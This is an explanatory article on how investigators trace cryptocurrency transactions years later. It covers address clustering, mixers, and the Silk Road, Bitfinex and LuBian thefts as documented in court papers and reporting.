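# Tracing cryptocurrency transactions years after they were made

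## What a public ledger records and how investigators read it

Cryptocurrency tracing means following digital coins from one holder to the next and finding out who the holders were. It relies on the blockchain, a public ledger of every transaction in a cryptocurrency. Anyone can copy and read it. Bitcoin, the oldest cryptocurrency, has had such a ledger since January 2009. The ledger contains no names, so many people at first thought Bitcoin was anonymous. But in *An Analysis of Anonymity in the Bitcoin System*, Reid and Harrigan (2011) combined the ledger with outside information to investigate an alleged theft of coins then worth about half a million dollars. Companies such as Chainalysis and Elliptic have since sold similar services.

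Investigators don't have to work quickly, because the ledger entry for a payment stays open to inspection. An entry that seemed uninformative at first may be useful ten years later. Retroactive tracing means tracing a transaction long after it was made, using information or methods that were unavailable or unused at the time.

### What one transaction contains

Bitcoin has no bank to check whether a payer has already spent the same coins elsewhere. In *Bitcoin* (2008), the paper that proposed the system, the pseudonymous Nakamoto solved this by making every transaction public, so that the network can agree on which of two conflicting payments came first. Computers known as miners collect new transactions into a block about every ten minutes, and each block contains a digest of the one before it. To alter an old entry, an attacker would have to redo the computation behind the entry's block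 and every later one, and then overtake the rest of the network.

An address is a string on the ledger that receives and holds coins. It has no name attached, and the private key is the secret number needed to spend its coins. A transaction consists mainly of inputs and outputs. Each output states an amount and, usually, the address that receives it. Conti, Kumar and colleagues explain in *A Survey on Security and Privacy Issues of Bitcoin* (2017) that an input contains no amount of its own but points back to one output of an earlier transaction and carries a signature made with the private key for that output's address. These pointers form a chain, so a reader can follow coins backwards as well as forwards. A transaction's time comes from its block, so it is approximate.

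A transaction has no field for the payer's name, the payee's name, a location or a purpose, though some transactions carry extra data for other applications. Nakamoto compared the public record to the tape of a stock exchange, which shows the time and size of each trade without naming the parties. The ledger also omits internet addresses, but the computer that broadcasts a transaction can leak its address to anyone listening on the network. Conti and colleagues cite an attack that matched Bitcoin users to internet addresses with nearly 30% accuracy. Such evidence is available years later only if someone logged it at the time and kept the log.

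### Grouping addresses: a worked example

Ines is an invented user with 5 coins, 3 of them at address A and 2 at address B. In May 2014 she buys a computer for 4 coins from a shop that takes payment at address S. Bitcoin does not let anyone spend part of an output. Her wallet, the software that keeps her private keys, therefore uses both outputs whole as inputs, sends 4 coins to S and returns the remaining 1 to her at a new address, C. (The example ignores the small fee that goes to the miner.)

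An analyst who has never heard of Ines sees A and B as the transaction's inputs and S and C as its outputs. The analyst then groups addresses that probably have one controller, using rules about how wallets build transactions. This is called address clustering. The common-input rule puts all the input addresses of a transaction in one group, because each input needs a signature from its own private key and one person usually holds all the keys. Nakamoto conceded in 2008 that this link was unavoidable. The analyst also merges groups that share an address. If B later appears as an input beside another address, F, then A, B and F form one group, even though A and F never appeared in the same transaction.

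The change rule adds the output that returns to the sender, which the analyst has to infer because nothing on the ledger marks it. Meiklejohn, Pomarole and colleagues, in *A Fistful of Bitcoins* (2013), looked for transactions in which one output address was appearing on the ledger for the first time, every other output address had appeared before, and no output went back to an input address. The shop at S has taken payments from earlier customers and C has no past, so C is the change. The amounts support this. If the price had been 1 coin, the 2-coin input would have covered it and the wallet would have had no reason to add the 3-coin input, whereas a payment of 4 coins needs both. *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (Möser and Narayanan, 2021) evaluates 26 variants of the change rule, including this inference from amounts. All of them are less reliable than the common-input rule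 because they depend on the habits of wallet software, and a few wrong links can merge the addresses of unrelated users into one very large group.

The analyst has grouped addresses A, B and C but still has no name for their owner. In June 2014 Ines sells her last coin, sending it from C to address E, which an exchange (a business that trades cryptocurrency for ordinary money) has assigned to her account. Exchanges typically collect customers' personal details to comply with anti-money-laundering law, a practice known as know-your-customer, and investigators can request these records. Deuber, Gruber and colleagues (2023), in *Argumentation Schemes for Blockchain Deanonymization*, call a link to an exchange arguably the most important identifying information in practice. Here the records give the analyst a name for C and, through clustering, for A and B. They therefore also give a name for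 the buyer of the computer, although the exchange played no part in that purchase. The inference could be wrong, because the deposit shows only that a coin from C reached Ines's account. Somebody else might have sent it to her to settle a debt, so a careful investigator would look for a second link.

Investigators can identify many addresses from a few labels. Meiklejohn and colleagues labelled 1,070 addresses by hand after making 344 transactions with exchanges, shops, gambling sites and other services. By clustering addresses and adding some labels that others had published, they named more than 1.8 million addresses. These addresses fell into only 2,197 of about 3.4 million clusters, but those clusters included the big exchanges, and a holder who wanted ordinary money was likely to use one.

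### How a mixer breaks the common-input rule

A mixer is a service or protocol that pools several users' coins to hide which incoming payment funded which outgoing one. CoinJoin is the type that directly defeats the common-input rule. Suppose Ines, instead of selling her coin, combines it with one coin from each of two strangers, at addresses X and Y, in a single transaction that pays one coin to each of three new addresses. Each participant checks that their own output is listed, then signs only their own input, and no one reveals a private key.

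An analyst who applies the common-input rule here will wrongly conclude that one person controls C, X and Y. Because groups that share an address are merged, the strangers' other addresses then join the same group as A and B. If the owner of X has an account at an exchange, the name in that customer file will be linked to Ines's computer. The three amounts are equal, so they don't help match the new addresses to their owners. An outsider knows only that each new address belongs to one of three people, who form the anonymity set, or group of possible owners.

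Meiklejohn and colleagues called the common-input rule "quite safe", reasoning that separate people would have to reveal their private keys to each other to appear as joint inputs. CoinJoin lets people combine inputs without sharing keys. Researchers have responded by filtering out transactions that look like CoinJoins before they cluster addresses, as *Exploring Unconfirmed Transactions for Effective Bitcoin Address Clustering* (2023) describes. The filter also matters legally, because police generally need suspicion against a particular person before they search a home, and Deuber and colleagues warn that a cluster that includes strangers' addresses may not provide it.

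Other mixers are businesses that take coins in and pay different coins out. The analyst can no longer link a customer's deposit to the same customer's payout, although the operator may know the link and may have kept a record of it. The more people use such a service, the better it hides each of them. Meiklejohn and colleagues tried four of these services. One stole their money, and another twice sent back their own coins, possibly because it had no other customers.

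Ethereum, another large public ledger, keeps a running balance for each account, much as a bank does. An ordinary transfer moves an amount from one account to another. It has no joint inputs and no change, so neither clustering rule applies, but anyone can still follow the transfers.

### Following coins, naming their holder, taking them

Flow tracing means following coins from address to address on the ledger, which anyone with a copy can do. For Ines's purchase and sale, the path runs from A and B to S and C, and from C to E. Attribution means linking an address to the person, organisation or system that controls it. Clustering helps with attribution by grouping addresses, but it doesn't name who controls them. A name has to come from an off-chain record (information kept outside the ledger), such as an exchange's customer file, a server log or files on a seized laptop.

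Controlling an address is also different from owning the coin held there. The exchange controls address E because it holds the private key and makes the transactions, but the coin belongs to Ines. Trades between two customers of the same exchange don't have to be recorded on the public ledger. Flow tracing therefore tends to stop at an exchange, and the investigator has to continue in the exchange's records.

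*United States v. Gratkowski*, a 2020 federal appeals court case about a criminal prosecution, shows the order in which investigators usually work. Agents used an outside service to find the group of addresses that a child-pornography website controlled, and then, as the law firm Baker McKenzie recounts, subpoenaed the exchange Coinbase. The court held, according to Justia's summary, that the defendant had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his information on the ledger.

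Finding the administrators of Wall Street Market, a darknet marketplace that police seized in 2019, took several rounds of tracing coins and identifying wallet owners. Deuber and colleagues reconstruct the investigation from the criminal complaint. Data from Hansa Market, a marketplace seized earlier, showed that one of its users had the same encryption key as one of the administrators. The data also identified the wallet that received that user's refunds, but this linked the wallet only to a nickname. Analysts at the US Postal Service then followed coins from the refund wallet into other wallets and, by their own account, through a commercial mixer to a payment company. The company's records contained an email address that led to a real person. The complaint does not name the software or the method, so outsiders cannot check the step through the mixer, on which the rest of the trace depended.

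Courts have accepted such work, usually alongside other evidence. When the operator of the mixer Bitcoin Fog stood trial in 2024, the judge admitted expert testimony based on Chainalysis's Reactor, a program that uses the common-input rule. The prosecution also had forum posts, analyses of internet addresses and materials from the defendant's possession, as Money Laundering News reported in *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024).

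Tracing coins does not give investigators control of them. To seize coins, they need the private key or the cooperation of a custodian, such as an exchange, that holds the key for a customer. Even if police are certain that Ines controls C, they cannot move the coin there unless they find her key or she gives it up. Once she deposits the coin at the exchange, they can ask the exchange to surrender it. In the Bitcoin Fog case, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, the jury granted forfeiture (the transfer to the state of property tied to a crime) of assets that included $349,625 and various cryptocurrencies in seized accounts at the exchange Kraken. One of these was Monero, a privacy coin (a cryptocurrency whose ledger hides senders, receivers or amounts). A custodian can surrender such coins even if nobody can trace them.

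### Three triggers of retroactive tracing

The ledger entry for Ines's computer has not changed since 2014, so if an investigator can learn more from it in 2024 than in 2014, one of three other things must have changed.

**A new method** is a new way of analysing ledger data and outside records that investigators already had or could have had. It may use a better rule for identifying change, a new program or more computing power. Möser and Narayanan, for instance, trained a classifier to recognise change and applied it to Bitcoin transactions going back to the start of the ledger. A machine that could break the cryptography would also count as a new method.

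**A new off-chain record** is information from outside the ledger that reaches the investigator only later. The record itself may be old, such as a server log from 2014 that police seize in 2019. In *Deanonymizing Tor hidden service users through Bitcoin transactions analysis*, Al Jawaheri and Boshmaf (2018) gathered addresses that people had posted on Twitter and on a Bitcoin forum, and used past payments to link 125 users to 20 hidden services. Hidden services are websites that conceal their location behind the anonymity network Tor. Users who have since become more careful remain exposed, because their old payments and posts can still be found. Off-chain records can also come from commercial data. In *When the cookie meets the blockchain*, Goldfeder, Kalodner and colleagues (2017) showed that advertising trackers on shopping sites typically receive enough detail about a purchase to identify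 the payment on the ledger, and that this also works for past purchases.

**A new act by the holder** is a later transaction, signed with the holder's private key, that adds information about older addresses to the ledger. Posting an address on a forum does not count, because the post is an off-chain record. Such acts are common. Möser and Narayanan found 35.26 million transactions, about 5.4% of all those up to June 2021, in which a later spend had apparently revealed the change address.

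A case may have more than one trigger. Something counts as a trigger if the identification would have failed without it.

Suppose now that Ines never made the June 2014 sale or joined a mixer, and that her 1 coin stayed at C. She also has 6 coins, which came from an illegal online market in 2013, at another address, D. Investigators know the market's payout address, M, but not who controls D, and nothing connects D with the computer. In 2024 she deposits everything at an exchange.

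| Year | Inputs | Outputs | What the ledger supports at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | M: 6 | D: 6 | The market paid 6 coins to an unknown person |
| 2014 | A: 3, B: 2 | S: 4, C: 1 | A and B, and probably C, have one controller |
| 2024 | C: 1, D: 6 | E: 7 | C and D have one controller, who paid 7 coins to an exchange |

The deposit puts D in the same group as C, and the customer file behind E contains Ines's name. Investigators can now connect her with a market payout from eleven years earlier and a purchase from ten years earlier. The link depends on a new act by the holder (the deposit) and a new off-chain record (the customer file). Without the deposit, investigators would have no file to request, and they need the file to put a name to the four grouped addresses. Both clustering rules were in use by 2013, so no new method was necessary.

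One of the two old payments is linked to Ines more securely than the other. The common-input rule ties D to C, but only the change rule ties C to A and B. If that inference is wrong, her name can be traced back only to C and D. If someone had paid another coin to A between the two transactions, and Ines had included it among the inputs in 2024, the common-input rule would have tied A directly to C and confirmed which output of the 2014 transaction was the change.

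## Court records: the Silk Road and Bitfinex seizures, step by step

In the invented case, Ines exposes her old addresses by spending from two of them together. Court records show that James Zhong, who stole about 50,000 bitcoin in 2012, made much the same mistake in 2020. Agents of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, took most of the coins from his house in November 2021. Less than three months later, federal agents seized even more coins from a 2016 theft at Bitfinex, a cryptocurrency exchange.

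In both cases an IRS agent set out the trace in a sworn document. The two documents are unusually detailed, but the agents wrote them to obtain court orders and could leave out whatever the orders didn't require. No jury considered the tracing in either case, unlike in the Bitcoin Fog trial, because Zhong and both Bitfinex defendants pleaded guilty.

### Zhong's theft and the seized servers

Silk Road was a darknet marketplace, mostly for drugs, that operated from 2011 to October 2013. It ran an internal bank, where users deposited bitcoin at addresses that Silk Road controlled and later requested withdrawals. McAleenan (2022), in *Affidavit in Support of Government’s Forfeiture Motion*, describes how Zhong exploited a flaw in the withdrawal system. On 19 September 2012 he deposited 500 bitcoin and, less than five seconds later, requested five withdrawals of 500 within the same second. Silk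 Road paid all five, which left him 2,000 bitcoin ahead. Over a few days he repeated this with about nine accounts and more than 140 transactions. By 24 September he had gathered the coins into two lots of about 40,000 and 10,000.

On the ledger, these payments looked much the same as a drug vendor withdrawing his earnings would have, so nothing there marked them as a theft. Silk Road also used a tumbler, a kind of built-in mixer. The tumbler passed payments through a series of dummy transactions to hide the link between buyer and vendor, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Forfeiture* (2020), filed in a related case. The evidence of the theft was in Silk Road's database, which listed every user's deposits and withdrawals and matched addresses to accounts.

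The authorities seized computers holding these records when they closed Silk Road in 2013. But McMillan (2023) reports in *The U.S. Cracked a $3.4 Billion Crypto Heist—and Bitcoin's Anonymity* that the records didn't reveal the theft at first, and that the authorities had not yet learned how to find the people behind addresses. McAleenan says his own investigation began in 2019. An IRS analyst worked through copies of the servers and found accounts that had never bought or sold anything but had withdrawn many times what they put in.

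The trace depended on the servers, an off-chain record that became available in 2013, because they showed which addresses had received the stolen coins. Their availability doesn't explain why the investigation started only in 2019. Inexperience with the ledger may be part of the reason, but comparing an account's deposits with its withdrawals requires no ledger analysis. Possibly nobody had looked for a theft from a criminal marketplace whose owner was unlikely to report one.

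Zhong meanwhile kept moving the coins. He sent the larger lot to new addresses in October 2013, March 2015, August 2017 and January 2018, among other times, moved the smaller lot about as often, and moved both on 1 May 2019. These transfers did little to hide the coins, because a reader of the ledger needs no clustering rule to follow 40,000 bitcoin moving in bulk from one address to another. But the transfers didn't reveal who he was, and for eight years the coins were easy to trace but had not been attributed to anyone.

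In August 2017 Bitcoin split into two currencies. The new one, Bitcoin Cash, copied the existing balances, so anyone who held bitcoin at the split also held the same amount of Bitcoin Cash. Zhong exchanged his 50,000 Bitcoin Cash for about 3,500 bitcoin at an overseas exchange, and prosecutors therefore count his total proceeds as about 53,500 bitcoin. The exchange might have kept records of this new transaction, but McAleenan cites none, relying instead on Zhong's laptop, where labels such as "BCH40K" marked the transactions. As far as the public papers show, the swap helped prove the case only after agents had his computer.

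### One sale and its change

Agents found Zhong through another exchange, which McAleenan describes as a prime broker for digital currency but doesn't name. Zhong opened an account there in March 2017. In 2019 he logged in from his home internet connection and sold about 118 bitcoin. McAleenan doesn't say in the affidavit that these coins were stolen, and McMillan reports that Zhong was mining hundreds of bitcoin a day in 2009, so he had an honest source of them. The sale left about 0.0775 bitcoin in change, which went to an address Zhong controlled.

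On 24 November 2020 Zhong divided the smaller lot of stolen coins among about ten addresses, one of which he had labelled "10K-IN" on his laptop. That address and the change address from the 2019 sale were both inputs to one transaction, so the common-input rule put them in the same group. McAleenan gives no date for this transaction, but it presumably came after the stolen coins reached 10K-IN on 24 November. McMillan, who relies on court records and an analysis by Elliptic, dates Zhong's mistake to 16 December 2020.

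The exchange then gave agents the IP address from which the customer had logged in, and the internet provider confirmed that the address was Zhong's. The provider's records showed it assigned to him from at least August 2016 to at least April 2021.

In the Ines example, the analyst had to infer which output of the 2014 purchase was the change. Here the exchange's records identified the change address, so the ledger link between Zhong's account and the stolen coins depended only on the common-input rule. The triggers were a new act by the holder (the joint spend) and new off-chain records (from the exchange and the internet provider).

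A new method is harder to find. In the IRS's *Historic $3.36 billion cryptocurrency seizure and conviction in connection with Silk Road* (2022), the US attorney credited "state-of-the-art cryptocurrency tracing" and old-fashioned police work. But the affidavit explains only one clustering rule, the common-input rule, which analysts had used for years. McAleenan also drew on records from an unnamed tracing company, which may have saved a lot of work. According to McMillan, agencies and tracing firms had by then built a kind of address book for the ledger, partly from data gathered in earlier cases, including Silk Road itself.

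### What CNBC's account adds

According to CoinDesk's *Jimmy Zhong Arrest Details Revealed in New Report* (2023), the investigation had mostly gone cold until Zhong called emergency services in Athens, Georgia. He reported that someone had stolen cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars from his home. The call features prominently in CNBC's *How To Steal And Lose More Than $3 Billion In Bitcoin* (2023), a documentary that includes interviews with the IRS investigators.

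McAleenan doesn't mention the call, but the two accounts are compatible, and the IRS announcement thanks the Athens-Clarke County police for their help. If the call did lead agents to Zhong, it counts as an off-chain record, like a forum post.

CNBC also reports that Zhong made a decisive mistake in September 2019 by sending about $800 in bitcoin to an exchange that checked its customers' identities. Bitcoin News repeats the figure and says that Chainalysis noticed the transfer. McAleenan describes no such deposit, but he does describe 0.0775 bitcoin in change from the 2019 sale. That change would have been worth $800 at about $10,300 a coin, a price well within bitcoin's range that year. CNBC's $800 may well be this change, in which case it went to Zhong's own address and not to an exchange.

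That would also reconcile the dates. The sale would have happened in September 2019, and the joint spend that connected its change with stolen coins would have happened in December 2020. This is a guess based on arithmetic, and neither CNBC nor the prosecutors confirm it. But if McAleenan's dates are right, the ledger link he describes could not have existed in September 2019, because the 10K-IN address received the stolen coins fourteen months later.

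The sources also give different dates for the theft. McMillan dates it to December 2012, while the court papers date it to September. The September date is more likely to be right, because the court papers draw on server records that time the withdrawals to the second.

### The search of Zhong's house

Agents searched Zhong's house in Gainesville, Georgia, on 9 November 2021. They recovered 50,491 bitcoin of the Silk Road proceeds on devices in an underground floor safe and on a small computer under blankets in a popcorn tin. Wallet files on the devices listed eleven of the addresses the agents had traced. The laptop contained Zhong's own accounts of the transactions, arranged in the same blocks of 40,000 and 10,000.

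Starting in March 2022, his lawyers handed over passphrases for the coins and surrendered about 861 more bitcoin from the proceeds. These actions are stronger evidence that he controlled the coins than any clustering rule can provide.

McAleenan wrote his affidavit a year after the search, so it combines what agents could see on the ledger with what they later read on the laptop. This matters most for the roughly 750 stolen bitcoin that Zhong put through a decentralised mixer in the year before the search. McAleenan bases his finding about the mixer on the ledger, the tracing company's records, the laptop and the coins Zhong surrendered, taken together, so an outsider can't tell how far agents could have followed those coins without the laptop.

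Zhong pleaded guilty to wire fraud on 4 November 2022, and a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison the following April. The government obtained final forfeiture orders for about 51,680 bitcoin, according to the IRS's *Silk Road dark web fraud defendant sentenced following seizure and forfeiture* (2023). A U.S. Department of Justice motion (2022) shows that prosecutors sought most of these coins through the old criminal case against Silk Road's founder, Ross Ulbricht.

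### Bitfinex: a theft with a known starting point

Tracers had a starting point for the Bitfinex theft that they lacked for Zhong's, because the exchange knew its own addresses. Janczewski's *Statement of Facts*, sworn on 7 February 2022, reports that a hacker broke into Bitfinex in August 2016 and made more than 2,000 unauthorised transactions. These moved 119,754 bitcoin, then worth about $71 million, to a wallet outside the exchange.

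Most of the coins stayed in that wallet until the government seized them. Around January 2017, a portion began to move in small amounts, often through what investigators call a peel chain. The holder of a large sum sends a small slice to one address and the remainder to a new address, then keeps splitting the remainder the same way. The slices often end up at exchanges. An investigator can track the main sum by following the remainder, but each slice needs a separate trace, and a computer program can produce thousands of them.

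Some of the slices went into accounts at AlphaBay, a darknet marketplace that operated from December 2014 to July 2017. Janczewski treats AlphaBay as a pass-through, where the launderers deposited coins and withdrew them again to break the trail. This broke the trail because a marketplace that pools its customers' coins hides the link between deposit and withdrawal, much as a commercial mixer does. Normally only the marketplace's own records contain that link.

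The *Statement of Facts* resumes the trace after the coins leave AlphaBay for several exchanges, but it doesn't explain how the agents followed them through AlphaBay. ForkLog reports that the closure of AlphaBay in 2017 gave law enforcement access to records of the transfers. Janczewski doesn't say this, so ForkLog's explanation should count as an inference. The inference is plausible, because his charts show specific sums entering and leaving numbered AlphaBay accounts, and the ledger contains no account numbers.

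Agents could instead have crossed the gap by matching deposits and withdrawals by size and timing. This gives only a probable link, but a criminal complaint needs only probable cause. Or they could have worked backwards from a spreadsheet in the cloud storage of Ilya Lichtenstein, the main suspect, which contained log-in details for exchange accounts that had received coins from AlphaBay. The spreadsheet links Lichtenstein to those accounts regardless of how the coins arrived, but it can't show that the coins came from Bitfinex.

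If AlphaBay's servers did supply the link, the trigger was a new off-chain record that police could have had from the summer of 2017, months after the coins passed through. The arrests came four and a half years later, so the wait for that record would account for only a small part of the delay.

### From borrowed names to real ones

The first coins withdrawn from AlphaBay went to six accounts at an American exchange that the *Statement of Facts* calls VCE 1 (for "virtual currency exchange"). The accounts were in the names of people with no connection to Lichtenstein. Investigators found two similar accounts and concluded that one person controlled all eight. The email addresses came from a single provider in India, and overlapping groups of the accounts shared internet addresses, had similar trading patterns or were opened close to the date of the theft. In February and March 2017 the exchange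 asked the holders of seven accounts to prove who they were. None replied, and the exchange froze the accounts, which held more than $186,000.

Money already withdrawn from several of these accounts came together in a peel chain, which funded a deposit on about 13 February 2017 into an account in Lichtenstein's own name at another American exchange. He had opened that account in January 2015 and verified it with his driving licence and a photograph of himself. The chain funded other deposits there in January, June and December 2017. He also used the account to buy gold, and gave the dealer his home address for delivery.

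The file that identified Lichtenstein was therefore older than the theft, and traceable coins reached his account about six months after the theft. These coins were a tiny fraction of the total, and most of the transfers were under five bitcoin. The chart of this route includes transactions from December 2016, but the text says that the stolen coins did not move until January 2017. The text may be imprecise, or the accounts may also have held coins from another source.

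A second route went through Monero, a privacy coin. Between November 2017 and April 2019, two accounts in the names of Russian nationals at another exchange, VCE 4, received about 20,000 Monero, which was converted to bitcoin. Much of the bitcoin went to accounts belonging to Lichtenstein, his wife Heather Morgan and their companies.

Agents started with the couple's named accounts and traced the deposits back to the two Monero accounts, but no further. Janczewski doesn't claim to have followed the Monero from there to Bitfinex. The evidence connecting it to the theft is circumstantial, including that earlier accounts in the laundering had also been used to convert funds into privacy coins.

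The couple's explanations to their exchanges became part of that evidence. In February 2017 Lichtenstein told one exchange that he had acquired his first bitcoin in 2011 and would trade only his own funds. Morgan told the same exchange in 2019 that her husband had given her cryptocurrency in 2014 and 2015. An exchange could not easily check such a story when it received the email, but investigators later compared the emails with the ledger and the records of several exchanges. They found that most of the couple's bitcoin there had come from the two Monero accounts, which dated from November 2017.

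Investigators could follow one small purchase on the ledger only as far as the seller of a gift card, and they needed company records for every step after that. On 3 May 2020 someone spent about 0.057 bitcoin on a $500 Walmart gift card. The coins came from a cluster that had received much of its money from the two Monero accounts. The buyer used a Russian email address and connected through a cloud computing company in New York, whose records showed that Lichtenstein was leasing the internet address. Part of the card's balance then paid for goods ordered in Morgan's name and delivered to the couple's home.

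### The file with the keys

In 2021 agents used a search warrant to copy Lichtenstein's cloud storage. Many of the files were encrypted. On 31 January 2022 agents decrypted several of them, including a list of 2,000 addresses with their private keys. They checked the list against the ledger and found that every address either held only coins from the hack or had never been used. By the next day they had approval to act urgently, without waiting for a warrant, and they used the keys to take the remaining 94,636 bitcoin, worth about $3.6 billion. A court issued a seizure warrant on 4 February.

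Janczewski doesn't say how the agents decrypted the file. They may have found the password elsewhere or guessed it, and he doesn't suggest that anyone broke the cryptography that protects the coins themselves. By the test used here, the file was a new off-chain record. The agents needed it to recover the coins but probably not to identify Lichtenstein, because the trail to his own accounts didn't depend on it. The file tied him directly to the whole hoard, while the trail had connected him with small sums.

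The *Statement of Facts* doesn't say what first directed agents to the couple, either. In a footnote, Janczewski acknowledges that private companies supplied information and that Bitfinex had offered a reward of up to 5% of any recovered property. He warns that these companies may have had a financial motive and says that the government vetted their leads. He doesn't name the companies or describe what they contributed, so outsiders can't judge how much of the tracing the government did itself.

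The 2022 charges covered money laundering and conspiracy to defraud the United States, but did not identify the hacker. The U.S. Department of Justice's case page, *United States v. Ilya Lichtenstein and Heather Morgan*, updated in October 2024, names Lichtenstein as the hacker. By then, he and Morgan had pleaded guilty, according to Unlock Blockchain. In November 2024 a judge sentenced him to five years in prison and her to eighteen months. During sentencing, prosecutors proposed returning the seized coins to Bitfinex as bitcoin rather than as dollars at the 2016 price.

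### Individual X

In November 2020, a year before the search of Zhong's house, the government took custody of about 69,370 bitcoin that another thief had stolen from Silk Road in 2012 and 2013. Prosecutors call this person Individual X and have not published a name.

The trace began earlier in 2020, when investigators had a tracing company analyse the payments that Silk Road had made, ZDNet reports. The company found 54 transactions, totalling 70,411 bitcoin, that were missing from Silk Road's own database, and investigators concluded that the coins had been stolen. Most of them, about 69,471, had gone to a single address in April 2013. The holder sent 101 bitcoin elsewhere and left the rest there, even though Ulbricht had threatened the thief to get them back, according to SecurityWeek's account of the complaint.

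Of the three cases, this one comes closest to having been triggered by a new method. The transactions had been on the ledger since 2013, and the government had held the database for almost as long. Then, in 2020, the company identified Silk Road's payments on the ledger thoroughly enough to notice which ones were missing from the database. It may have used better clustering or just a fuller list of Silk Road's addresses, but it isn't clear from the public account which.

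Even less is known about how investigators identified the person behind the address. The U.S. Department of Justice says only that further investigation linked the funds to Individual X. The complaint also discusses BTC-e, an exchange that American prosecutors had indicted in January 2017, as Security Affairs notes. BTC-e's customer records might have supplied the name, but that is speculation.

Individual X agreed to forfeit the coins, according to The Block's *U.S. officials seize 'more than $1 billion in bitcoin'*. Fortune (2021) thought the deal probably involved handing over the wallet's password, because the cryptography is practically unbreakable. A case listing at OffshoreAlert shows that a court later awarded the coins to the government over several rival claimants, including Ulbricht.

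### Where the years went

Each of the three seizures came between five and a half and about nine years after the theft, but what happened in those years differed from case to case.

| | Zhong | Bitfinex | Individual X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | September 2012 | August 2016 | 2012 to 2013 |
| Holder first ties stolen coins to an identifying account | December 2020 | January or February 2017 | Not public |
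| Seizure | November 2021 | January to February 2022 | November 2020 |
| Wait for the holder's mistake | About 8 years | About 6 months | Unknown |
| Wait from the mistake to the seizure | About 11 months | About 5 years | Unknown |
| Share of coins unspent at seizure | 94% | 79% | 99% |

The eight-year figure for Zhong depends on which event you count from. He had an exchange account four and a half years after the theft, and the sale that produced the incriminating change came after about seven. On the evidence in the affidavit, neither would have exposed him if he had not later spent the change together with stolen coins. For most of that time, the authorities could watch the coins move but could not identify their owner from the ledger. They entered his house within a year of his mistake.

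Lichtenstein sent traceable coins to an account with his photograph on file almost immediately, but it took five years for the transfer to lead investigators to him. In principle, that mistake was enough to identify him. But an investigator in 2017 would have had to trace the coins through AlphaBay, recognize that a group of accounts under false names belonged together, and then pick out a transfer of a couple of bitcoin among thousands of others. It's unclear how long each step took, because Janczewski dates the transactions but seldom the discoveries.

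This limits what anyone can infer from the length of a delay. After nine years without an arrest, an outsider can't tell whether the ledger contains nothing to identify the holder, or whether an exchange has had the decisive record in its files since the first months and nobody has yet made the connection.

### What was left to recover

The 50,491 bitcoin found in Zhong's house were 94% of the roughly 53,500 that prosecutors attribute to the theft, a total that includes the coins he got for his Bitcoin Cash. His later surrenders raised the recovered share to 96%. The Bitfinex share is 79%, or 94,636 of the 119,754 stolen bitcoin. The coins at Individual X's address made up nearly 99% of the 70,411 missing from Silk Road.

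Late recovery worked because the holders had kept so many of the coins. It also brought in far more money than an immediate recovery would have, because bitcoin's price had risen. The Bitfinex coins were worth about $71 million when the hacker took them, and the 79% that agents seized was worth about fifty times that amount. McMillan values Zhong's coins at around $600,000 in 2012 and more than $3.3 billion on the day of the search. By Zhong's sentencing in April 2023, the forfeited coins had lost more than half their value since the seizures.

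Figures of 79% to 99% are unlikely to be typical of stolen cryptocurrency. A large untouched balance is visible to everyone and gives agents, tracing companies and victims a reason to keep working on a case for years. A record seizure is less likely when a thief sells everything in the first month, because no such balance remains and even a perfect trace would lead to coins held by other people.

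The holders' reasons for keeping the coins aren't fully known. Janczewski's description suggests that selling was hard for Lichtenstein and Morgan, who lost several accounts when exchanges asked questions. Zhong had less trouble spending. McMillan describes a $16 million spree that began in 2017, though Zhong also had bitcoin of his own and the court papers don't show which coins paid for it. Rising prices would have given all three a reason to wait.

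In all three cases, the authorities got what they needed to move the coins from the holder: devices and passphrases from Zhong, a cloud file from Lichtenstein and, very likely, a password from Individual X. They used tracing to identify whom to search or bargain with.

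## Reports by analytics firms and journalists on old thefts

The agents who traced Zhong and Lichtenstein described their findings under oath and had legal powers to get records. Analytics firms and journalists have no such powers, so they work from the ledger and whatever other records they can collect, buy or persuade a source to share. They also decide for themselves how much of their method to publish. But they can investigate thefts that no police force has announced. In 2025 one of these firms revealed a theft of more bitcoin than was stolen from Bitfinex.

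### LuBian: a theft that nobody reported

LuBian was a mining pool, which combines many machines' computing power to earn the new coins that Bitcoin pays miners. In May 2020 it had almost 6% of the network's computing power. On 2 August 2025 Arkham (2025), a company that puts names to addresses on public ledgers, announced that a hacker had apparently taken 127,426 bitcoin from LuBian in the last days of December 2020. The coins were worth $3.5 billion then and about $14.5 billion when Arkham announced the theft. According to Arkham, neither LuBian nor the hacker had publicly acknowledged it.

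The transfers had been publicly visible for more than four and a half years. LuBian had also stopped mining in early 2021, but according to DL News, observers blamed regulatory pressure in China and Iran, where its machines reportedly were. As in Zhong's case, nothing on the ledger marked the withdrawals as a theft, and outsiders had no records from LuBian that could reveal it.

A programming mistake raised suspicion. A Bitcoin private key should be chosen at random from roughly 2<sup>256</sup> possibilities, far too many for anyone to search. Some wallet programs chose it with the Mersenne Twister, a random-number generator that isn't meant for cryptography, and started the generator from one of only 2<sup>32</sup> values, or about 4.3 billion. The generator always produces the same sequence from the same starting value, so someone who knows how the program works can try every starting value,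 calculate the resulting addresses and look them up on the ledger. If one of them has received coins, the searcher has found a real wallet and its private key.

A volunteer research group, Milk Sad, published this flaw in 2023, after thieves had begun exploiting it in the tool Libbitcoin Explorer. The group is named after the first two words of the recovery phrase that the tool generates when the computer's clock reads zero. The largest thefts occurred around 12 July 2023. The group did not identify the thieves, and it then searched the ledger for wallets created with similar mistakes.

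In *Update #7*, Reitter (2024) described 36 wallets with weak keys, nine of them with large holdings. Together the wallets held more than 53,500 bitcoin at their peak in November 2020, and about 50,700 of those left on 28 December. One address received over 14,000 bitcoin in less than a year, roughly 11,000 of it directly as mining rewards. Miners usually add a short text to the transaction that pays their reward, and many of the texts in this address's reward transactions contained "lubian.com", which pointed to LuBian.

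Reitter didn't conclude that the coins had been stolen. Bitcoin's price was at a record high that December and the mining rewards to these wallets stopped at the same time, so the owners might have sold their coins or their business. He also conceded that the weak keys added little to what the ledger already showed about the wallets. The ledger had included the pool's name since 2020, and journalists had written about the mining address. But the keys did show that anyone with a gaming computer could have taken the coins within a few days.

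### What Arkham added

Reitter published the withdrawal, the main addresses and the pool's name fifteen months before Arkham's report, though Arkham says it was the first to report the theft. Arkham contributed by calling the withdrawal a theft, giving a much larger total, and pointing out some messages on the ledger.

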